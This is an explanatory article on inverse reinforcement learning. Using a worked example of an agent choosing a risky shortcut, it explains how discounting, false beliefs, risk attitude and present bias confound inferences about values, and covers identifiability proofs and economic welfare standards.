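# Inferring what an agent values when it takes risky shortcuts for short-term reward

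## Why a risky shortcut is hard to interpret

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what an agent values from what it does. The agent can be a person, an animal or a computer program. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, a number for how good or bad each outcome is, and an algorithm finds by trial and error the behaviour that collects the most reward. Good rewards are hard to write by hand, which is one reason to learn them from behaviour instead. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the inverse problem in 2000. Economists had worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how closely the mathematics of the two fields agrees. The largest application they know of used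 110 million trips on Google Maps to infer how travellers trade distance against traffic, hills, safety and scenery.

Inferring an agent's values from its actions requires an assumption about how those values lead to actions. The usual assumption is that the agent pursues its values competently, apart from some random error. This is reasonable for an expert driver parking a car, but less so for someone who accepts a later risk for an early gain, because several quite different states of mind can lead to that choice.

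### One choice at a fork

Suppose an agent stands at a fork in a path. Home is worth 10 to the agent and is one step away by a shortcut or four steps away by a detour. The detour is safe, but the shortcut carries a p = 10% chance of an illness that sets in D = 10 steps after the agent leaves the fork and lowers the agent's utility by h = 60.

If the agent gave all moments equal weight, there would be little to decide. The detour would be worth 10, and the shortcut 10 minus a tenth of 60, which is 4. But this agent is impatient. It multiplies the value of anything t steps away by γᵗ, where γ (gamma) is 0.8, so each further step of delay takes off a fifth of what was left. From the fork, the two routes look like this:

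- shortcut: 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ × 60 ≈ 7.36
- detour: 0.8⁴ × 10 ≈ 4.10

The agent takes the shortcut, which is clearly the better option by its own valuation. Discounting over ten steps reduces the penalty for illness from 60 to about 6.4, and the one-in-ten chance of illness reduces the expected penalty to 0.64.

Now take the position of an observer who sees the choice and wants to know h. Let the observer have every other advantage: the layout of the paths, the true odds, the delay, and the fact that home is worth 10. The shortcut beats the detour exactly when

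10γ − pγᴰh > 10γ⁴, or equivalently h < 10(γ − γ⁴) / (pγᴰ).

So the choice puts a ceiling on h, and the height of the ceiling depends on the γ that the observer plugs in.

| γ the observer assumes | what the choice implies about h |
|---|---|
| 0.80 (correct) | below about 364 |
| 0.90 | below about 70 |
| 0.95 | below about 23 |
| 0.99 | below about 3.25 |

An observer who assumes γ = 0.99 must conclude that the agent minds the illness less than a third as much as it likes being home, when it actually minds the illness six times as much as it likes being home. An observer who knows the correct γ, and so how impatient the agent is, avoids this mistake but still learns very little, because the agent's choice is consistent with an illness penalty of 300, 60 or zero.

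Like impatience, a mistaken belief about the odds can hide a large h. Suppose a patient agent, with γ = 0.99, dreads the illness at the full 60. If it knows the odds, it values the shortcut at 4.47 and the detour at 9.61, so it takes the detour. If it believes the chance of illness is below about 0.54%, it takes the shortcut. An observer who sees only that choice can't tell whether the agent dreads the illness but is impatient, dreads it but is misinformed, or doesn't care about it.

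False beliefs like this are common. In an essay on how IRL fails when its model of the agent is wrong, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the walker knew it was closed will infer that they like walking. Steinhardt and Evans also describe someone taking a drug that is widely known not to work, who may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. An agent may also still be learning how its environment works. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, because standard IRL assumes the agent is approximately optimal, and an agent that is still learning isn't.

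A taste for risk would also explain the shortcut. Lazzati and Metelli (2024) point out in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* that most IRL models assume the agent cares only about the average result. Their own model adds a utility function, a curve that converts the total reward from a whole course of events into how much the agent values that total. If the curve is a straight line, the agent is indifferent to risk. If it bends upward, the highest totals get disproportionate weight, so the agent accepts more variance for a chance at them. A downward bend has the opposite effect. A patient, well-informed agent with h = 60 could therefore still take the shortcut if its curve bent upward sharply enough.

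The curve would have to bend very sharply. A lucky trip through the shortcut is worth 9.90 to the patient agent and the detour is worth 9.61, so each unit of that small extra gain would have to weigh about twenty times as much as a unit of the loss from falling ill. Risk-seeking is a strained explanation with these numbers, though it wouldn't be with a bigger prize at the end of the shortcut. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that the curve makes no difference when outcomes are certain, so if the shortcut always made the agent ill, risk-seeking couldn't explain the choice, but indifference or impatience still could. A person's appetite for risk can also change with how much they have already earned. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people to take a sure €50 over a gamble on €150 when they have earned nothing so far, but to be more willing to gamble when they already have €1,000.

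### The parts of the inference

The fork is a small example of a Markov decision process (MDP), the model of sequential choice that both IRL and dynamic discrete choice use. An MDP consists of states, actions, the chances of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward for each step. A state must include everything that affects what happens next. In the example, "at home" is therefore incomplete. The state must also include whether the agent came by the shortcut and how many steps ago, since the chance of falling ill depends on both.

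A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An observer could learn it by watching the agent for long enough. At the fork, the policy might be to take the shortcut always, or nineteen times in twenty. The reward function, which the observer wants to infer, assigns +10 to reaching home, −h to falling ill, and zero to everything else. These values are before discounting, so if h is 60, the reward for illness is −60 even if the agent at the fork discounts it to −6.4. IRL infers the reward function from the policy or from samples of behaviour. In the example, the observer already knows everything except h.

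A behavioural model is the observer's assumption about how an agent with a given reward function chooses its actions. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) defines it as a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. An IRL algorithm inverts that function to infer a reward function from a policy. The behavioural model includes the discount rate, the agent's beliefs about the odds and its attitude to risk. The table above came from inverting one behavioural model, "the agent always takes the best route", at four discount rates.

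Real agents don't always take the best route, so a model that assumes they do fails at the first mistake. This is usually fixed by assuming that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the discounted value of taking that action and then acting well, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. The more value an error loses, the rarer it is. With β = 1, the impatient agent at the fork takes the shortcut about 96% of the time. The patient, well-informed agent with the same dread of illness takes it about 0.6% of the time, or 37% if β is 0.1. So under this model, one trip through the shortcut makes large values of h less likely but doesn't rule out any value.

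Choice frequencies carry more information than a single choice does. Under Boltzmann rationality, the logarithm of the odds between two actions equals β times the gap between their values, so an observer who sees the agent face the same choice many times can measure the size of the gap, here 3.26, as well as its sign. If the observer has the correct β, γ and p, they can then solve for h and get 60. An observer who wrongly assumes γ = 0.99 gets a very different answer from the same frequencies. At that discount rate, the gap would be only 0.29 if h were zero, and raising it to 3.26 requires an h of about −33, which would mean that the agent likes being ill. If β is also unknown, the observer can avoid this conclusion by assuming that the agent is much more reliable than it is, but then they again infer an h between zero and 3.25. This mismatch between the observer's behavioural model and the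 way the agent really chooses is called misspecification, and more data doesn't correct it.

Economists use the same formula but interpret it differently. In dynamic discrete choice, as Rawat and Rust explain, the agent always picks its best option, and its behaviour looks random only because the observer can't see everything the agent sees. On this interpretation, the 4% of trips by the detour would be days when the agent had an errand on the way, rather than slips.

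### Discounting, and agents that abandon their plans

Exponential discounting multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that economists treat the discount factor γ as a real feature of a person's preferences, a willingness to trade the present against the future. In reinforcement learning, γ also keeps endless sums of reward finite and makes the standard algorithms converge, so engineers often set it as a tuning parameter. This practice carries over awkwardly to IRL. Skalse and Abate (2023) remark in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that researchers often pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to establish afterwards which value was used. The observer at the fork followed normal practice in using 0.99.

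Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt). This weight drops steeply at first and then levels off. With k = 1, delaying a reward from zero steps to one halves its value, while delaying it from ten steps to eleven reduces its value by only about 8%. Skalse and Abate cite as the reason for their study a large body of work in the behavioural sciences, which finds that this curve fits the behaviour of people and other animals better than the exponential one.

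Hyperbolic and exponential agents are almost impossible to tell apart at the fork. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 values the shortcut at 4.45 and the detour at 2, so it takes the shortcut, which implies that h is below 330. For the exponential agent, the upper bound on h was 364.

A cruder possibility is an agent with a fixed planning horizon, which counts everything up to n steps ahead in full and nothing beyond. If n is 1, 2 or 3, this myopic agent sees that the shortcut leads home, but it doesn't look far enough ahead to see the end of the detour or the illness. It would take the shortcut whatever the value of h, so its choice puts no upper limit on h.

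The important difference between exponential and hyperbolic discounting appears over time. In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent can buy a gym membership (reward −1) or go home (reward 0). If it buys the membership, it can then either exercise (−16) and enjoy the benefits afterward (+30), or go home after all. Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t).

At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1 and going home is worth 0, so the agent wants to join and exercise. One step later, the agent has paid for the membership, the exercise is immediate, and the benefits are one step away, so the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. Going home is still worth 0, so the agent now prefers to go home, even though the gym hasn't changed and the agent has learned nothing new. This reversal is due to present bias, the extra weight the agent gives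 to whatever is immediate. An exponential discounter never reverses its ranking this way, because each passing step multiplies every future value by the same factor. Exponential discounting is the only kind with this property, a 1955 result that Skalse and Abate credit to the economist Robert Strotz.

The rewards and discount function of such an agent don't determine what it does, and Skalse and Abate distinguish three possibilities. A resolute agent sticks to the ranking it had at the start, so it buys the membership and exercises. A naive agent chooses the plan that is best from its current position without foreseeing that it will change its mind, so it buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it wouldn't use a membership and would end up at −1, so it goes home without buying one. Under exponential discounting, all three show the same ordinary optimal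 behaviour.

All three agents have the same reward function and the same discount function, but an observer can reach different conclusions about what they value. An observer who knows the negative rewards for joining and exercising, and who assumes that each agent is a patient exponential discounter with γ = 0.99, would calculate that the plan is worth carrying out if being fit is worth more than about 17.2. The observer would correctly infer that the resolute agent values fitness above 17.2, since the true value is 30, but would wrongly infer that the sophisticated agent values it below 17.2. No value of fitness explains the naive agent's behavior, because paying for a membership and then going home is always worse than going straight home. The observer would have to attribute the purchase to error or assume that the agent enjoys buying memberships.

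The hyperbolic agent with k = 1 and h = 60 shows the same reversal as it walks towards the fork. From six or more steps away, it prefers the detour, because three extra steps on the way home hardly matter but the illness still does. From five or fewer steps away, it prefers the shortcut. A resolute agent that made its plan early would take the detour. A naive agent would plan to take the detour but then take the shortcut. A sophisticated agent would foresee this change, but would still take the shortcut because nothing on the path lets it bind itself to the detour. The gym can separate naive from sophisticated agents because the payment comes before the moment of temptation, but the fork can't. How much behaviour reveals depends on the layout of the environment, so an observer can learn more by watching the agent in several well-chosen settings than at a single fork.

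### Predicting an agent and learning what it values

Whether this matters depends on what the inference is for. Skalse and Abate distinguish two uses of IRL. One is imitation, where the inferred reward is used to reproduce or predict behaviour and needn't match anything in the agent. The other is preference elicitation, which aims to find out what the agent wants.

A wrong explanation of an agent's behaviour is often good enough to predict it. Every explanation of the choice at the fork, from indifference to love of risk, predicts that the agent will take the shortcut next time. A better behavioural model can still improve the predictions. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual full-horizon planner with one whose foresight is limited and varies from moment to moment. They tested it on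 people playing two computer games. On episodes held back from training, the share of actions predicted correctly rose from 0.549 to 0.647 in a road-crossing game and from 0.629 to 0.718 in a highway-overtaking game. These scores don't measure whether the inferred reward is the one the players had. The inferred reward was consistent with the one from the standard method, and the largest change was in the account of how people plan.

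Even a reward that leaves out everything the agent cares about can predict its behaviour accurately. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. For the impatient agent at the fork with β = 1, that means about −0.04 for stepping into the shortcut, −3.30 for starting on the detour, and zero for everything else. This reward reproduces the agent's behaviour perfectly, though it includes neither home nor the illness. It fails only when something changes. If the chance of illness rose to 50% and the agent knew it, the agent would take the shortcut only about 66% of the time, but this reward would still predict 96%. An observer can therefore predict behaviour without the right explanation while circumstances stay close to those in which the data were collected, but begins to need it as they change.

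Scoring a model on its predictions can also favour the wrong values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the true goal could predict every day correctly, but a few small errors about how the person pursues that goal would make it less accurate than the model with the wrong values.

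Another test of the inference used a case of procrastination. Alice has nine days to do a tedious piece of work, puts it off, and does it on the last possible day. A noise-free optimal agent would do the work on the first day or never, since waiting gains nothing. So after watching Alice relax for six days, an observer who assumes she is optimal apart from random error is very confident that the task matters less to her than the effort of doing it. When she does it after all, the observer can explain it only by heavy random error, and the estimate returns to about where it started, despite nine days of data. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

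The difference matters once somebody acts on the inference, because the right action varies even when the behaviour is identical. Suppose an assistant at the fork can give the agent a vaccine at a price the agent would feel as a loss of 1 unit. If h is below 3.25, the vaccine prevents an expected loss of at most a third of a unit, so a helpful assistant would not give it. If h is 60, the vaccine prevents an expected loss of 6 units, so the assistant would give it. If the agent has a false belief about the odds, a warning sign might help more, though it would do nothing for an agent that knows the odds and doesn't care.

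At the fork, the impatient agent values the vaccine at only 0.64 and would refuse to pay 1 for it. Whether an assistant should buy it anyway depends on whether the agent's impatience is a mistake or, as economists usually treat it, one of the agent's values. The choice data don't show which it is. In an essay on inferring goals from behaviour, Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person would only mimic the person, errors included. To do better by the person's own standards, a machine needs an account of which parts of the behaviour are errors, and he calls that account "the main affair". He regards even what he calls the easy version of the problem as wide open. In that version, the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations, and has only to find some reasonable approximation to what the person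 wants.

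## Proofs that behaviour alone does not separate values from haste

The easy version of Christiano's problem gives the observer a table of what a person would do in every situation. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that such a table is compatible with every reward function unless the observer assumes something about how the person gets from reward to action. They also argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't resolve this ambiguity.

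### One policy, many explanations

The proof splits an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains everything about how the agent chooses, including its discounting, beliefs and mistakes. A behavioural model is the observer's guess at the planner. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

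The rival accounts of the fork are all pairs of this sort. One combines a planner that discounts at γ = 0.8 with an illness penalty of h = 60. Another combines a patient planner, with γ = 0.99, and a penalty of h = 2. Both agents take the shortcut, but their choices differ if the illness sets in one step after the fork instead of ten. The impatient agent then values the shortcut at 8 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 3.2 and the detour at 4.10, so it takes the detour. The patient agent, which hardly minds being ill, still takes the shortcut because it values the shortcut at 9.70 and the detour at 9.61. An observer who sees both forks can therefore tell these two agents apart.

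Mindermann and Armstrong show that even an observer who has seen the agent's behaviour in every setting cannot rule out any reward function. For any reward function R and any policy π, the planner p that ignores its input and always returns π satisfies p(R) = π.

From any policy they also build some complete pairs, which they call degenerate. For the agent that always takes the shortcut and walks on home, these are:

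- **An indifferent agent.** The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner returns the policy regardless. The agent wants nothing and takes the shortcut anyway.
- **A greedy agent.** The reward is 1 for whatever action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the highest immediate reward. Stepping into the shortcut earns 1 and starting on the detour earns 0. The agent wants exactly the action it takes, and home and illness drop out of its values.
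- **An anti-greedy agent.** Both signs flip. Stepping into the shortcut earns −1, the detour earns 0, and the planner picks the lowest reward it can find. The agent hates everything it does.

A planner with perfect foresight would also follow the policy if given the greedy agent's reward, because doing so earns the maximum of 1 at every step. In an earlier essay, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong therefore calls this agent fully rational and its opposite fully anti-rational.

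The sign flip also works on the true pair. Consider an agent that values home at −10 and illness at +60, and always chooses the option it values least. It values the shortcut at −7.36 and the detour at −4.10, so it takes the shortcut. It would also match the impatient agent in every other setting, but an assistant that believed this account would keep the agent away from home and try to make it ill.

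An observer could rule out such absurdities by hand, but it is harder to rule out a pair that moves the agent's haste from the planner into the reward. Let the state include the time since the agent reached the fork, and take a planner that doesn't discount at all. Give it a reward that shrinks by a fifth each step, so that getting home after t steps is worth 10 × 0.8ᵗ and falling ill after t steps is worth −60 × 0.8ᵗ. At every moment, this agent's valuations equal the impatient agent's multiplied by a common factor, so the two agents choose alike in every environment. On the first account, with haste in the planner, the agent values avoiding the illness at 60 whenever it comes, but its haste makes it neglect this. On the second, it plans perfectly and values avoiding an illness ten steps away at only 6.4. The vaccine that costs 1 unit prevents an expected loss of 6 on the first account and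 0.64 on the second. An assistant should therefore buy it only if the first account is right, and an observer cannot tell from behaviour whether it is.

Every compatible pair gives the observed policy a probability of one, so seeing the policy doesn't change a Bayesian observer's odds between any two pairs. An observer who starts out thinking haste and fading concern are equally likely will still think so afterwards.

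Guessing wrongly what an agent values can lead to large regret, which Mindermann and Armstrong define as the gap between what the best possible policy would earn under the true reward and what the chosen policy earns. They use a result from Everitt and colleagues showing that, for any policy an assistant follows, some reward function gives it at least half the worst regret that any policy could incur. If there are two options and the assistant has no idea which one the agent wants, tossing a coin achieves this bound, and no other method can guarantee less regret.

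### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the true pair

The theorem is unsurprising by itself, because a similar result holds for almost any kind of learning if every hypothesis is allowed. The standard remedy is to favour simple hypotheses, which seems like it should rule out planners that ignore their input.

Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. Take the shortest program that outputs any compatible pair. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward, and it outputs the policy. Add a few more instructions, such as "give reward 1 for the policy's action and 0 for the rest, then pick the highest", and it outputs the greedy pair. The extra instructions have a fixed length c, however complicated the agent is. So

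complexity of the greedy pair ≤ complexity of the simplest compatible pair + c,

and the same bound holds for the indifferent and anti-greedy pairs.

The size of c depends on the programming language. An object's complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and one could design a language in which the single symbol 0 encodes the true pair. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which these few operations are short, and rely on intuition to judge what counts as short.

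Even a small c matters because the usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight with each extra bit. If the true pair were the simplest and the greedy pair were 20 bits longer, the prior would favour the true pair by about a million to one. To conclude that simplicity misleads the observer, Mindermann and Armstrong also need the true pair to be longer than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is and argue for this informally.

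"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues mainly that a believable account of a person contains a lot of detail about the person's errors. In anchoring experiments, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full planner-reward pair implies a figure for regret in every state, so it must specify how strong this effect is for chocolate and for wine, and for different people. The degenerate pairs imply only trivial figures, such as zero regret everywhere for the indifferent and greedy agents. The paper adds that judgements about what counts as an error can't follow from the policy alone, because they vary between cultures and even within one person, depending on the order of the questions. It also notes that centuries of work on rationality have produced no simple recipe for it.

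These considerations show that the true pair is complicated, but the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than the degenerate pairs. A person's behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that generates it might use the person's real values and way of planning. If so, every degenerate pair has to contain that program plus a wrapper, and the true pair is simpler. The argument also seems to prove too much. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics because one can always build a degenerate rival with empty starting conditions and a "law" that lists everything that happens.

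If we have seen the agent choose at only one fork, "it likes that path" is a far shorter explanation than any that includes a discount rate and an illness, so choosing the simplest explanation gives the wrong answer. With thousands of forks that differ in their delays and odds, a list of the agent's choices grows long, while "home 10, illness −60, γ = 0.8" stays the same length. For a program that really contains a reward table and a discount rate, the true pair of planner and reward could well be the simplest explanation, but it is much less clear that a human brain divides into a planner and a reward at all.

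Simplicity still doesn't rule out the reversed pair. Putting a minus sign on both planner and reward adds next to nothing to a program, and doing it again restores the original, so neither version can be much longer than the other. For example, "choose the best, where illness is bad" and "choose the worst, where illness is good" are about equally simple. This part of the result needs no conjecture, and it shows that simplicity can't determine even whether the agent wants to be ill. Simplicity also doesn't help with the agent whose concern fades by the clock, since its program just has the factor 0.8 in a different place.

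Machine learning systems use rougher penalties on complexity, called regularisation, instead of computing Kolmogorov complexity. In a note introducing a repost of Armstrong's essay, Rohin Shah points out that the proof doesn't clearly apply to these penalties, though he thinks it suggests they would fail too.

### Short records and long plans

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without constructing any strange agents. He argues that we could model a person's behaviour perfectly and still not know which parts of it are mistakes. He expects that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be no easier than building a complete model of their behaviour. If there is a principled answer to what the brain optimises, he thinks it is most likely something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an assistant to maximise for them. He grants that values can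 be inferred from behaviour in narrow domains such as driving somewhere, where people are nearly rational and a simple model of error is about right. He doubts that this extends to designing a city or running a company.

This argument from difficulty doesn't rule out that psychology will one day supply the missing model of error. Christiano thinks psychology is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

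Real observers have far less than the complete table. Steinhardt and Evans point out that most data on behaviour consist of short glimpses of many people, while long-term plans show up only in long records of one person. They compare this to opinion polls that question different voters each time. If a candidate gains 2 points after a speech, perhaps 2% of voters switched to her, or 6% switched to her and 4% switched away. Similarly, an observer who watches 1,000 strangers pass the fork once each and sees 600 take the shortcut can't tell whether 600 of them always take it or all of them take it 60% of the time. The first pattern suggests that people have different values or estimate the odds differently, and the second suggests that they are nearly indifferent.

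Long records of one person can still have systematic gaps. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a student whose online reading is recorded, but not the exam it prepares for or the internship that follows. At the fork, the illness would be missing from the record. An observer who stops watching when the agent gets home sees the reward of every trip and none of the harm. The observer also misses whatever the agent later does to avoid or treat the illness, and those actions would be good evidence about h.

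Better data would solve these problems. Shah notes that short records wouldn't matter to an observer who had the whole policy. These problems add to the limit the theorem establishes, and they may be the larger difficulty for anyone working with actual data.

### What the observer has to assume

One objection to the theorem is that it assumes nothing about planners, while anyone who infers values in practice does. Mindermann and Armstrong agree, and take the result as a reason to ask what the missing assumptions are. They call them "normative assumptions", meaning claims about which rewards are likely or what counts as nearly rational. These claims distinguish between planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy, and no observation could establish them.

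A natural candidate is the assumption that agents are fairly good at getting what they want. This rules out the anti-greedy agent and the agent that likes being ill, but not the greedy one, which gets what it wants at every step. A further assumption, that rewards attach to outcomes such as home and illness rather than to actions, rules out the greedy agent. With the shortcut-taker, however, an observer who assumes competence will favour any account on which the agent is making no mistake, and so has already decided against haste. The observer would conclude from a single fork that the agent doesn't much mind being ill, and from the complete policy that its concern really does fade with time.

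Another reply is that people manage this inference all the time. They call each other impulsive and often agree about it. Experiments in which people explain one another's choices by temptation support this. Mindermann and Armstrong answer that people must then share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. *Humans interpreting humans*, a later essay, gives examples, such as the beliefs that someone who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is probably angry, and that someone who is drunk is worse at carrying out long-term plans. In a 2020 talk, Armstrong said that programmers supply such beliefs without noticing. If a clickbait filter removes an article that the programmer thinks is fine, the programmer calls it a bug and patches it, which puts their own values into the system. This works because people's values are similar. Shah and colleagues tried to make a machine learn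 the planner from data instead, but they also had to start from assumptions.

These assumptions are usable because people agree on them, but they do not necessarily hold for every agent. The belief about drunkenness is well founded for humans but would help little in interpreting a program written by strangers.

In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong tests the assumption that people's expressions of regret are accurate. Someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and says they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. Under the assumption, they prefer the sword. This doesn't establish that they are rational, because they might be an anti-rational person who wants the sword, also wants to lie about it, and fails at lying. But if they can also act to raise their chance of getting the sword, and repeatedly do so, the simplest explanation is that they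 want it and know how to get it. Simplicity is useful here because the assumption about regret has already settled which item they prefer.

The observer has to restrict the assumption, because people also say they are happy with a present to please the relative who gave it. The more conditions the observer adds, the less the inference relies on simplicity. At the fork, it also matters when the agent expresses regret. An agent that has fallen ill and wishes it had taken the detour may only be regretting its bad luck. If it expresses the same wish while still healthy, it regrets the choice itself, which is better evidence that it minds the risk more than its behaviour suggests.

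An observer might also look inside the agent. *Anchoring vs taste* describes a simple agent that prices a chocolate bar at £1 or £3. In one scenario the price depends on an irrelevant input, and in another it depends on whether the bar contains nuts. Under an assumption about the agent's internal variables, the first effect counts as a bias and the second as a taste. Inspecting the shortcut-taker in a similar way could show whether it looks up the illness at all, what odds it uses, and where the factor 0.8 enters the calculation. But Armstrong warned in his talk that the parts of an agent don't come with labels. If an unlabelled diagram shows knowledge and preferences both feeding into action, one could swap the two names and the diagram would fit the agent just as well.

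So a sufficient assumption for the fork would have to include three claims: that the agent does better than chance by its own values, that those values concern home and illness, and that discounting belongs to the planner, so that the illness counts at its full 60. An observer who accepted all three could infer h from choice frequencies, but the third is the one people dispute.

### When plans and later choices conflict

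*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* opens with a machine that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, after which it presses a different button. Knowing the machine's whole program does not settle what it wants. It may want to press the first button, in which case the switch acts like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch releases it from an annoying obligation. Or its wants may change when the switch is pressed.

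The same ambiguity arises for the hyperbolic agent with h = 60, whose preference changes with its distance from the fork. As it walks towards the fork, it prefers the detour until it is five steps away and the shortcut from then on. Economists have argued for decades about which of these preferences an outsider should respect.

O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), study the conflict with a simpler discount function. The agent discounts exponentially at a rate δ, and then multiplies everything except the present moment by a further factor β:

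value now = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …),

where u₀ is the utility of the present moment, u₁ that of the next, and so on. If β is below 1, the agent has present bias. In their example, someone can do seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. Let δ be 1 and β be 0.8. On February 1 the two options weigh 5.6 and 6.4, so the person prefers to do the seven hours. On April 1 the seven hours are immediate and weigh 7, while the eight hours still weigh 6.4, so the person puts the work off.

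O'Donoghue and Rabin think that in most situations the natural standard is the long-run view, meaning what the person would want, if fully informed, for their own future behaviour. In the formula, this means setting β to 1. By this standard, the person should do the seven hours and the walker should take the detour. The long-run view is appealing because someone judging from a distance can weigh all the outcomes when none is close enough to tempt them. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) give the best objection in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, which is that distance may distort judgement too. One could argue that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and intellectualise it too much beforehand. Adopting the long-run view requires assuming that this is wrong, which is itself a normative assumption.

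A related standard uses the preferences of the earliest self. Rasmusen (2012) describes a model of smoking by Gruber and Kőszegi that treats a smoker as a series of selves and maximises the utility of the first. Under this standard, the answer depends on when the record starts. The walker's first self wants the detour if the record begins six steps from the fork, but the shortcut if it begins one step later.

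One can instead count the person's preferences at every moment, and call an outcome better only if it is at least as good from all of those moments and better from some. O'Donoghue and Rabin say that most of their own comparisons roughly meet this standard. By this standard, the naive agent that buys a gym membership and then goes home does worse than if it had gone straight home, because the outcome is worse judged from the start and no better judged from the next step, when the fee has already been paid. But the standard is least useful when the agent's preferences at different moments conflict, which is when an assistant most needs guidance. It doesn't determine whether the agent should have exercised, because exercising is worth +1 from the start and −1 a step later, and it doesn't rank the walker's two routes.

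Bernheim and Rangel define welfare by choice instead of searching for underlying preferences. An option x is unambiguously better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. They treat the time of choice as an "ancillary condition", something that affects behaviour but that a planner shouldn't regard as part of the options. Since the walker would choose the detour from far away and the shortcut from nearby, neither is unambiguously better. A slower shortcut with the same risk would be unambiguously worse than the original, since the walker wouldn't choose it over the original from any distance. Someone could rank the detour and the original shortcut by declaring either the nearby or the distant choices irrelevant, but Bernheim and Rangel argue that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy".

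Their rule never overrules a choice, which is also its main weakness. Under the rule, an agent that always takes the shortcut because of a false belief about the odds counts as better off taking it, unless the observer has an independent reason to discard those choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow for discarding choices made in confusion, but identifying the confusion takes evidence or judgement from outside the choices. They also concede that if conflicts were common enough, choice might become nearly useless as a guide. They cite the economist Robert Sugden as going further and rejecting choice as a foundation for judging what makes people better off, because people's choices are so hard to rationalise coherently. But rejecting choice entirely leaves an observer who has only choices with nothing to infer values from.

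Suppose that the walker will take the shortcut and can pay 1 unit at the fork for a vaccine that removes the risk. From two or more steps away, it wants to buy the vaccine when it arrives. At the fork, it weighs the price at 1 and the illness at about 0.55, so it refuses. Under the long-run view, an assistant should buy the vaccine, but Bernheim and Rangel's rule does not determine whether it should.

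The exponential agent with γ = 0.8, by contrast, never changes its mind. It refuses the vaccine at the fork and would refuse it however far ahead it chose. Bernheim and Rangel's rule therefore endorses the refusal, as does the long-run view, which removes β but keeps δ. Both count steady impatience, however severe, as part of what the agent values. Under either, haste is open to doubt only when it makes the agent reverse its own plans.

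## Proofs about an observer who models the agent's impatience, correctly or not

Suppose an observer knows that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, and also knows β, the layout of the environment, the probability of each outcome and the discount rate. The observer then knows exactly how the agent turns rewards into choices, which rules out planners that ignore their input and agents that always pick the option they value least. The observer still can't determine the reward function, because the agent's behaviour doesn't show when it receives its rewards.

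### Moving rewards through time

An agent with γ = 0.4 chooses between option A, which pays 1 now, and option B, which pays 0 now and 2 at the next step. The agent values B at 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so it prefers A. If B instead paid 0.8 now and 0 later, the agent would still value it at 0.8 when choosing. With β = 1, the agent picks A about 55% of the time under either reward, so the observer can't tell the two rewards apart from these choices, however many it sees.

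A planner with γ = 0.99 should choose B under the first reward, where B is worth 1.98, but A under the second, where B is worth 0.8. An assistant trying to do what the agent would do if it were patient needs to know which reward is the true one, and it can't tell from the agent's behaviour.

The change to B is an example of potential shaping. A potential Φ assigns a number to each state, and the shaped reward for a step is

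new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

The agent gets an extra γΦ on entering a state and loses Φ on leaving it. Since the loss comes one step later, the agent discounts it to γΦ, and the two cancel. In the example, the state that follows B has a potential of 2 and every other state has a potential of zero. So B gains 0.8 on entering that state and loses 2 on leaving it.

Economists reached the main result first. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that two rewards for states and actions essentially differ only by a potential if they produce the same choice probabilities with the same discount factor and transition probabilities.

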